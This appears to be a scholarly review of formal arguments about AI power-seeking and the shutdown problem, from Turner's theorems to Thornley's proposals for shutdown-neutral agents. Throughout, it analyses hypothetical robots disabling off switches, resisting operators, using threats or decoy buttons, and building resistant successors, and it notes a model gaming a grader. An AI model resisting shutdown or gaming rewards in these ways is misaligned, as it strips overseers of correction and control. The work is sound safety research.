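Maximizing expected utility does not imply having goals, because without a restriction on the utility function, everything maximizes expected utility, including the twitching robot. To conclude that advanced AI will resist shutdown, one has to argue separately that it will care about what happens in the world. There are reasons to expect that it will, since developers increasingly train AI systems on long tasks and reward them for results, and a system that merely twitched would earn no reward. But these reasons concern what developers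 want and how they train AI systems, and do not depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

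## 2019 to 2026: theorems about seeking power

The coherence argument doesn't establish what an advanced AI would care about. One way around this is to assume that an agent has some unknown goal and count how many of the possible goals would give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; final version 2021) turned such a count into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Rohin Shah, the critic of the coherence argument, was a co-author. They wanted to make the predictions of Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell precise, and they took Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example from the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Their model of the agent came from reinforcement learning.

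### Four places to end up

A Markov decision process is a simplified world made of states. The agent always knows which state it is in and can take certain actions there. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. An agent that follows an optimal policy is rational by the textbook's definition if the performance measure is that total.

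A simple example is a robot in a hallway with two actions. One shuts it down, and shutdown is a terminal state, which it can never leave. The other takes it into a lobby with doors to three rooms, A, B and C, and it stays forever in whichever room it enters. The robot is completely patient, so it maximizes its average reward over an endless future. Because it spends only a brief time in the hallway and lobby, their rewards don't affect its choice, which depends only on the four rewards for shutdown and the three rooms.

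Suppose someone draws the values of the three rooms and of shutdown independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4 and staying on is best with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best with probability 99/100. Staying on is more likely to be best because all but one of the options require it, and this holds even if the robot doesn't fear death.

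However, the robot's choice depends on how much it values future rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, it looks only one step ahead and compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the lobby. If the two rewards come from the same distribution, the robot stays on with probability 1/2.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

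power of state s = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V(s, R) is the highest total of discounted rewards that an agent with reward function R can expect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the robot's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. The lobby has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards, so going into the lobby counts as seeking power.

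### Counting by swapping rewards

These figures depend on the distribution. If the reward is certain to be 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the highest possible power and the robot always chooses it. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that would hold for any starting distribution.

If a reward function makes shutdown best, such as one that gives 10 to shutdown, 6 to room A, 3 to room B and 1 to room C, then swapping the rewards of shutdown and A produces a reward function that makes staying on best. Each reward function that favors shutdown has a different partner of this kind, so at least as many arrangements of the same four numbers favor staying on as favor shutdown. Counting the arrangements gives a stronger result, since the 10 falls on shutdown in six of the 24 and on a room in the other 18. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved only the "at least as many" version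 in general, and a follow-up paper proved that the ratio grows with the number of options.

The same method works in larger worlds. In the video game Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to a "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorems partly avoid Shah's objection that every behaviour maximizes something, because their rewards depend only on states. For example, if the three rooms had connecting doors, no reward function of this kind would make it strictly best for the robot to alternate between A and B forever, since it could do at least as well by staying in the better room.

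"Most reward functions" means that for any set of rewards, most ways of assigning them to states favor staying on, counting each assignment once. It does not mean that most of the reward functions engineers write, or most of the goals that training produces, favor staying on. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some assignments may be likelier than others in practice. For example, if designers make shutdown the best option nine times out of ten, and the rewards are assigned at random the tenth time, the robot stays on with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%.

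The theorems also cover only finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and agents that act optimally. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measures self-preservation in AI agents, cites the shutdown result as one reason to look for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that the theorems do not establish that learned policies or deployed systems will inevitably seek power.

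### Agents that do not optimize

No real system is optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, asked how much of the result depends on optimality. They consider any decision procedure directed by an input, such as a utility function or the reward used in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some way of rearranging inputs turns every input that makes it favor the first set into one that makes it favor the second. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same input twice, at least n times as many inputs make the procedure favor the second set as make it favor the first.

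In their main example, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. For each rule, the table counts the assignments that make survival (getting either fruit) more likely than death, and those that make it less likely.

| Rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equal | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
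| Take the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Choose at random, with exponentially higher odds for better outcomes (Boltzmann rationality) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 (satisficing) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Choose at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All of these rules are retargetable except the last, which is unaffected by any change in the utilities. Turner and Tadepalli's list also includes an agent that draws k options at random and takes the best of them, and a quantilizer, which chooses at random from some top fraction of its options.

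The decision rule makes so little difference in the last column because the first five rules ignore whether an outcome is death or a cherry. Across the six arrangements, every outcome has each utility equally often, so each of these rules selects it a third of the time. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so each rule selects survival two-thirds of the time.

Some foresight is still necessary, because "choosing at random" here means picking a final outcome at random and then bringing it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. The hallway robot stays on with probability 3/4 if it picks one of its four final states at random, but 1/2 if it picks one of its two immediate actions at random.

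A learning algorithm must also be capable enough for a change in rewards to redirect what it learns to do. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the DQN algorithm never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for keys and swords cannot direct it to the other rooms. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms become more retargetable, or easier to redirect in this way, as they become more capable, and that advanced reinforcement learning would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward. Retargetability is useful to developers, who want one method that can train a system for many tasks. But developers choose their rewards deliberately, so a tendency that holds for most possible settings may not hold for the ones they choose.

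### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar, both at DeepMind, tried to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. For the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a random goal from the training-compatible set.

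The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Training has fixed the rewards of the states that the agent visited, but any rearrangement of rewards among the unvisited states is still compatible with training. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 8 once, while another state gives 3 per visit, and the agent can return to it often enough that its visits, after discounting, count as two. Shutting down is better, by 8 to 6. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is better, by 16 to 3. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that an agent with n such states to return to avoids shutdown for n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is again 3/4 when there are three states.

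This improves on sampling from all possible goals, but it depends on several assumptions besides the random choice. The agent must learn a goal, and rewards cannot be negative. The second condition excludes the vacuum-cleaning exercise in the 1995 textbook, where the agent loses a point for every action and avoids further losses by turning off. The agent must also be unable to reach any state it saw in training, and shutdown must be new to it. If developers train a system to accept shutdown, they at least partly determine the reward that the proof requires to be free to vary. The theorem is most relevant to situations so unfamiliar that this training might not carry over.

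### Biases without a drive to survive

Philosophers have examined whether an agent with random goals would be likely to seek survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires. He assumes that every possible world has the same average desirability, with a symmetrical spread around it, and that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes the others. Under these assumptions, when Sia faces a single choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

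With three or more acts, Sia is biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose that acts X and Y each lead to one certain outcome, while Z leads to either of two other outcomes, depending on a coin toss. If desirability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Z is the best act with probability 7/24, or about 29%, and X and Y are each best about 35% of the time. Z is best less often because its value is the average of two outcomes, which is less likely to be extremely high. The bias is small, and Gallow proves that each of three acts has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, provided the acts lead to different worlds.

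Gallow also finds biases towards preserving desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, and would not give "better than even odds" to any of them. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

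The bias towards keeping later choices open explains the hallway example. The robot has four plans: shut down, or stay on and enter A, B or C. Any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, but three of the four involve staying on. Gallow doubts whether survival in the real world is like this example. If Sia is a very disruptive agent, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it. Gallow adds that an agent may not pursue something even if having it would help. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

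In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow that the incentive to survive does not depend on any distribution of goals. This is essentially Bostrom's informal argument, and it is sound for any goal that takes time to achieve. But it replaces an assumption about how goals are distributed with one about what the goal is. Clark concedes that the argument gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so no predictions follow from it alone.

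### When power is worth the price

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the thesis that assumes less about rewards and environments than the earlier theorems. The agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. Its utility function is random, under weaker assumptions than Gallow's: swapping outcomes does not change the probabilities, every utility function is possible, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

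Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and more. Suppose the hallway robot could still shut itself down from the lobby. Three quarters of the time, it strictly prefers a room, so it enters the lobby. Otherwise it prefers shutdown, which is available either way, so it tosses a coin. It therefore enters the lobby with probability 3/4 + 1/8, or 7/8. If a situation extends the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney also proves weaker results for cases in which one range contains the other only after relabelling the outcomes.

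This gives Tarsney an argument for survival that Gallow does not accept. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could presumably get much the same one by doing nothing. On Gallow's approach, a world with an idle Sia differs from one without Sia, and Sia may care about the difference. The disagreement is about whether an idle agent can be treated as equivalent to a destroyed one. Tarsney is right to call this an idealization, because people might behave differently around an idle machine than around one they had switched off.

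Many choices cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option I lets the agent eliminate one and gives the other three equal chances. Option J lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, which assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, has an expected utility of 1 from I and 5/6 from J. A hard-to-please agent, which assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, has an expected utility of 1/3 from I and 1/2 from J. Nobody can say which option a random agent will probably choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will do.

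The chess robot chooses between a 90% chance of 100 wins and a guaranteed 99 wins. None of Tarsney's definitions can rank these two lotteries either. No relabelling of the outcomes turns one into the other.

Tarsney thinks the thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked. Most goals would then justify considerable sacrifices and risks to gain that power. The thesis may predict little in a world of many rivals, where even the most powerful have limited control.

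Someone more worried than Tarsney could object that the incompleteness result assumes almost total ignorance of the agent's goals, when developers know more than that. A system rewarded only for finishing a difficult task might well be hard to please, so it would favor option J and value anything that raised its chance of success. But knowing how a system was trained can also be a reason to expect less power-seeking. Tarsney suggests that a random agent is no more likely to dislike power than to like it for its own sake, and training a system to avoid seizing control would make dislike more likely.

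Tarsney also leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it might fail. The hallway gives some idea. Suppose the robot can get into the lobby only by resisting its operators, which works with probability p. Failure leads to a fifth outcome, such as being dismantled. If all five rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that maximizes expected utility resists with probability:

p × 3/4 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2 + p/4

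The robot resists with probability 50% + p/4, where p is the chance that resistance works. That comes to 75% when resistance always works and 52.5% when it works one time in ten. Only the p/4 comes from the convergence argument. The 50% is what someone with no information would assign to either of two options, including options that have nothing to do with power. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". That is true if the 50% is a real estimate, but in this example it reflects only a lack of information.

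### From staying on to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines whether the theorems support the conclusion people most often want from them, that AI would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and so would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. The catastrophe argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad makes three objections to deriving it from Turner and colleagues' theorems.

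The theorems are about avoiding shutdown, which Thorstad places at a later stage of the argument. An agent trying to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but so could an agent with no such aim. Thorstad is right about this, and Turner and colleagues offered only a conjecture to connect resisting shutdown with disempowering humanity. But their result also applies to agents whose goals are only slightly wrong. People who deploy such an agent expect to notice and correct its mistakes, which they cannot do if it prevents them from switching it off. The result is therefore relevant to whether small errors can be fixed, even if it doesn't show that those errors will be catastrophic.

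Thorstad next objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent can only count sheep. If the hallway robot can choose among nine such states and three rooms, and all twelve rewards are independent, it goes to Dreamland with probability 9/12. By the logic of the theorems, designers could make AI safe by adding more dream states. If a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as roughly equivalent, counting them is a bad way to predict its behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown also relied on counting states.

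Defenders of the theorems should probably accept the second half of this dilemma. If the nine dreams share one reward, the robot again stays on with probability 3/4. The three rooms must then differ in ways that matter to the robot's goal, because the probability falls to 1/2 if they also share a reward. There is often good reason to think they do differ. A robot that wants to deliver coffee can deliver it in some rooms but not others, and never in Dreamland. But this reason, like Clark's argument, comes from what the goal is about, and the theorems do not supply it.

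Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values and isn't influenced by rearranged versions of them. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of arrangements that favor crime but doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent with reasonably good training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

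Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial answer, since it varies only the values that training has left open. But it still assumes a random choice among those values, which is what Thorstad disputes. Thorstad's example, however, relies on what everyone knows about how people acquire their values, and the question is whether training instills values as reliably in situations that no one anticipated. Thorstad notes that GPT-4o, when asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumors. This is good evidence that the model understands the moral point, but weaker evidence about what a system does during a long task. The late snapshot of o3 had presumably also learned that people should keep promises, but it usually broke its own when it had read about a grader that rewards finishing the task.

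### Goals and decision rules

The probability of 3/4 in the hallway example comes almost entirely from the assumption about how goals are distributed. If the four rewards are interchangeable, a maximizer, a minimizer and a robot that picks a final state at random all stay on three quarters of the time. A different distribution can produce almost any probability between 0 and 1.

Even when an agent's goal is known, its behavior depends on its decision rule. If the rewards are 10 for room A, 6 for shutdown, 3 for room B and 1 for room C, a maximizer stays on, while a satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 5 shuts down half the time. The rule also determines what an agent will give up or risk to stay on. The figure of 1/2 + p/4 assumes that the robot weighs success against failure by expected utility, as do Tarsney's results about the risks that agents will take for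 power. Clark's calculations require all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and Clark accepts that the calculations do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences of the kind that Thornley has proposed building. If such an agent does not rank shutdown against any of the three rooms, its preferences do not require it to give up anything to stay on.

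## The off-switch decision under other decision theories

Most of the theorems about power keep the decision rule fixed and vary the goal. The usual rule is maximizing expected utility, which Tarsney calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". Keeping the chess robot's goal fixed and varying the rule can show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the robot cares only about games won and counts every win equally. It expects 90 wins if it leaves its off switch alone and 99 if it gives up a win to disable the switch, so it disables the switch if it maximizes expected utility.

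### Settling for good enough

If a satisficing robot's threshold is 80 expected wins, both acts reach it. The robot takes whichever it considers first, and leaving the switch alone may well come first because it requires no plan.

A threshold of 80 wins permits the robot to leave the switch alone only while the chance of shutdown is 20% or less. At 25%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 75 wins, so disabling it is the only acceptable act. Designers can lower the threshold, but then the robot may settle for fewer wins. The rule also permits drastic plans, such as building a second robot that maximizes wins. This plan would easily pass the threshold, and a satisficer that thought of it first would carry it out.

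Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful alternative in 2016, called quantilizing. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as what a person would do in the robot's place. It ranks the actions by expected utility and then draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q at 10%, the robot's behaviour depends on how often the base distribution disables switches:

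| Chance of disabling in the base distribution | Chance that the quantilizer disables |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% or more | 100% |

No action can become more than 1/q times (here, ten times) as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted behaviour, and designers need not know in advance which actions are harmful. But they do need a base distribution in which harmful actions are very rare. A smaller q yields more wins but less protection, and at q = 0.1% even the robot in the first row is certain to disable its switch.

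The guarantee also weakens with repetition. A robot that draws a new action every day, with a 1% chance of disabling its off-switch each time, has a 63% chance of disabling it at least once in 100 days. The robot could instead draw a single plan for all 100 days, but its designers would then need a distribution over 100-day plans that they trust.

### Rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes

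A robot that follows maximin, the most cautious of the standard rules, disables its off switch. Under maximin, an agent picks the act whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of leaving the switch alone is no wins, and the worst outcome of disabling it is 99. Because maximin doesn't use probabilities, the robot would disable the switch to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of shutdown, even if doing so meant giving up 99 of its 100 wins. Under maximax, an agent compares best outcomes instead, so the robot leaves the switch alone because 100 wins is more than 99.

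In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak described a rule between maximin and expected utility. For an act with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, it is:

risk-weighted value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) is just p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is p², the agent is risk-averse, and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9² × 100 = 81. Disabling it is still worth 99, so the advantage of disabling grows from 9 wins to 18. This robot will disable the switch if the chance of shutdown is above about 0.5%, compared with 1% for the maximizer. Buchak's agents can violate the independence axiom, so they need not maximize expected utility. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) mentions a closely related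 theory, rank-dependent utility, among those that economists have proposed because people's choices depart from expected utility.

A cautious agent would disable the switch because the example assumes that disabling it is safe. Suppose instead that the attempt fails 5% of the time, and that when it fails, the operators switch the robot off and remove some past wins from its record. The table gives the value of each act under four rules, one of which averages an act's expected value with the value of its worst outcome.

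| Rule | Leave alone | Disable, never fails | Disable, failure costs 50 past wins | Disable, failure costs 100 past wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wins | 90 | 99 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | 81 | 99 | 84.5 | 79.6 |
| Half expected wins, half worst outcome | 45 | 99 | 20.8 | −5.5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 99 | −50 | −100 |

A punishment of 50 wins deters the last two robots but not the first two. The p² robot's risk aversion does little to help the operators. The maximizer is deterred once the punishment exceeds 81 wins, but the p² robot is not deterred until about 86, because leaving the switch alone is also a gamble. Punishment works best on agents that focus on the worst case, however unlikely. Even these agents need a punishment worse than shutdown. If a failed attempt led only to shutdown, the worst outcome of either act would be no wins, and maximin would not favour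 either.

### When the choice is also evidence

Philosophers also disagree about which probabilities an agent should use to calculate expected utility. Under causal decision theory, the agent weighs the outcomes that an act would cause. Under evidential decision theory, it uses the probability of each outcome given that it performs the act, so an act's expected utility can depend on what the act indicates about things it does not affect. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere it runs, including in copies of the agent and accurate predictions of it.

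All three decision theories assign a value of 90 to the chess robot leaving the switch alone and 99 to disabling it. The values are the same because disabling the switch causes the chance of shutdown to fall, and the robot's choice is not evidence of anything else that matters.

Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different choices if the operators tested an exact copy of the robot yesterday. They scheduled 50 games for the robot if the copy disabled its off switch, and 100 if it didn't. The robot can't change the schedule now, but the copy's choice matches the robot's 95% of the time.

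- A causal robot reasons that it cannot change the schedule. Disabling the switch is better if there are 100 games (99 wins against 90) and also if there are 50 (49 against 45), so it disables the switch.
- An evidential robot expects 0.95 × 49 + 0.05 × 99 = 51.5 wins if it disables the switch and 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 45 = 87.75 if it does not, so it leaves the switch alone.
- A functional robot also leaves the switch alone, because the copy was running the same procedure.

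Evidential and functional decision theory disagree when the correlation has some other source. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes some robots likely to disable their switches and also limits them to 50 games. If 90% of robots that disable their switches have the fault and 10% of the others do, an evidential robot expects 54 wins from disabling and 85.5 from leaving the switch alone. It leaves the switch alone to avoid bad news about itself. The causal and functional robots disable it, since neither the act nor the procedure behind it produces the fault. (Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a robot aware of its own inclinations already has the bad news, so acting on them would tell it nothing more.)

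Developers test copies of their systems before releasing them. In the example, the threat of fewer games deters only a robot that treats its copy's choice as connected to its own.

### Caring only about the current game

Changing the robot's goal can stop it from disabling its off switch, which most of these changes to its decision rule do not. Suppose the robot still maximizes expected utility but values only the game it is playing, which it will win if nobody switches it off. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of winning by 0.1 but reduce its utility by the value of a whole win, so it leaves the switch alone.

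If the robot cares about its next n wins, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9n and disabling it is worth n − 1, so it disables the switch if it looks more than 10 wins ahead. If disabling the switch lost it only a twentieth of a win instead of a whole win, even the robot that cares only about the current game would disable it.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved a theorem about agents that have complete and transitive preferences and will sometimes accept less now for more later. Any such agent will in some cases give something up early on to prevent or cause its own shutdown. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

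Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts in the second period to finding 50 in the first. Suppose it also does not care whether it shuts down after the first period or spends the second finding nothing. It will then give up all 50 facts in the first period to avoid shutdown and find 101 in the second. Thornley thinks training impatient agents is promising, but any patience that makes an agent more useful also makes it willing to give up more to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent with no patience would look only one action ahead and would seem to people to be "flailing wildly".

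### Why complete preferences cause trouble

Thornley proved two other theorems, which show why an agent with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about whether its shutdown button is pressed. None of the three theorems requires the agent to maximize expected utility, so they cover more kinds of agent than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of shutdown. The agent reliably tries to prevent the pressing if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and reliably tries to cause it if it prefers what will happen with the button pressed. The proof needs six conditions. Among other things, the agent must think at least one step ahead, prefer a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers, and not mind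 tampering with the button as such.

The second theorem shows that such an agent will rarely lack a preference. Suppose the fact-finding agent can have a short life or a long one, can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, completeness and transitivity require it to prefer a long life with 5 facts to the same short life. For each short life, the agent can therefore be indifferent to at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In those cases it has some reason to interfere with the button.

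Designers could try to avoid the first theorem's conclusion by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts they could be confident that the training had worked. An agent that has learned not to block people's access to the button may still build a decoy button, make threats, or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

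In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request can change an agent's preferences in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on would have bad consequences, as in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes will view tampering with a button differently once someone has asked it to shut down, so it violates the condition that it not mind tampering.

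Both points depend on the agent's goal. Robbie the hotel-booking robot would heed a request to shut down, but the chess robot would learn from it only that shutdown has become more likely. If the chance rises from 10% to 60%, the chess robot can expect 40 wins if it leaves the switch alone and still 99 if it disables it, so the request gives it more reason to disable the switch. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects AI to be this unconcerned with people's wishes has to argue for it, especially if they claim it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is fair, and Thornley's theorems don't provide such an argument. They do show that the button gives no independent protection if the agent turns out not to care about people.

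### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

All three theorems can fail if the agent's preferences are incomplete. Only the last two assume completeness, but the first matters only if the agent prefers one state of the button to the other. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life lasts until someone shuts the agent down. The agent might prefer a short life with 5 facts to a short life with 4, but it would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however many facts each contained.

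In this account, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. An extra dollar did not settle the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but a large enough sum might. For Thornley's agent, no improvement or deterioration is large enough to create a preference between lives of different lengths.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference between a short life and a long one would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice it would never choose between a life that is certainly short and one that is certainly long, because both resisting and allowing shutdown leave some chance of each. Resisting only changes the odds, and the agent satisfies a further condition under which it would not give anything up to make a long life more likely. Thornley illustrates this condition with an ice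 cream shop that spins a wheel to pick a customer's flavour. A customer who has no preference among the flavours on the wheel would not pay the server a dollar to make one of them more likely.

Suppose the chess robot plays no games in a short life and all 100 in a long one, and that disabling the switch cuts the chance of a short life from 10% to one in a million.

| | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
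|---|---|---|
| If life is short | 0 wins | 0 wins |
| If life is long | 100 wins | 99 wins |

Leaving the switch alone is at least as good in each row and better in one, so the robot leaves it alone. The maximizer would still disable the switch, because it takes the probabilities of the two rows into account. Similarly, in Thornley's own example, a misaligned agent that wants paperclips would raise its expected output from 1.2 to 1.8 by resisting shutdown. It allows shutdown because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip however long it ran.

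The one-in-a-million chance is essential. In the original version of the example, disabling the switch makes a short life impossible, so the two acts have different sets of possible lengths and the robot may choose either at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent would never treat any length as impossible, because no evidence could then change its mind, and it would be willing to bet everything against that length for no gain. This is a good argument about an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't cover a real system that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero.

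### Whether such an agent would be useful

The comparison by rows often gives no answer. Suppose an agent that manages a user's money can gain $1 now or $3 later, and there is a 1% chance that someone will shut it down before the later payment. Taking the dollar is better if life is short, and waiting is better if life is long. To settle such cases, Thornley adds some conditions and derives a stronger rule, under which the agent adds up the utility of an act for each possible length and ignores the probabilities of the lengths:

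value of an act = utility if life is short + utility if life is long

If a dollar has the same utility in either life, taking the money now is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. The chess robot still leaves its switch alone, because that is worth 100 and interfering with it is worth 99. The agent behaves much like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it cannot influence when it will shut down.

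Ignoring those probabilities can lose the agent money. If the later payment were only $1.50, the agent would score taking the dollar at 2 and waiting at 1.5, so it would take the dollar, even though waiting would bring in $1.485 on average. Designers can correct for this by training the agent to give more weight to outcomes in longer lives, but they have to choose the weights before they know how likely each length will be.

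Thornley discusses two kinds of situation in which the agent might still resist. In one, it might do so by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Having several buttons in different places would make this much less of a problem.

The other kind is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent thinks that resisting and surviving would show it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second period instead of 2. If life is long, resisting now looks better (10 paperclips against 3), so under the stronger rule the agent resists. This can happen even to a causal decision theorist, because the evidence comes from the length of its life and not from its choice. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly. If surviving after barely trying would be even stronger evidence of its power, the agent does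 best to barely try. In Thornley's example, this raises its chance of survival from 10% to 10.01%.

The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents* quotes a concession, made in a reply during a discussion of the proposal, that the structure of the agent's preferences does not guarantee that it won't. But exact copies would share the original's neutrality, and making capable agents without it would probably require a training process that people could notice. The original would not sacrifice anything to hide that process merely to avoid an early shutdown.

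Thornley does not expect money pumps to push the agent into completing its preferences, since it can make a plan and stick to it.

### Training agents to be neutral

An ordinary reward would not produce these preferences, because an agent that can get more reward from a long life will learn to choose one every time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns:

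reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.
- a is how often the agent has already chosen the length it has now chosen.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the most that an agent could collect in a life of that length.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short life multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Since the agent cannot remember which length is due, it does best by choosing each half the time and then collecting as much as possible. Dividing by m removes the advantage that long lives would otherwise have.

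The first experiments used very simple agents in a single gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to neural networks and to boards that the agents had not seen in training. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, but can reach a coin worth 4 only if it first steps on a button that delays shutdown. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and collects the best coin available in either case.

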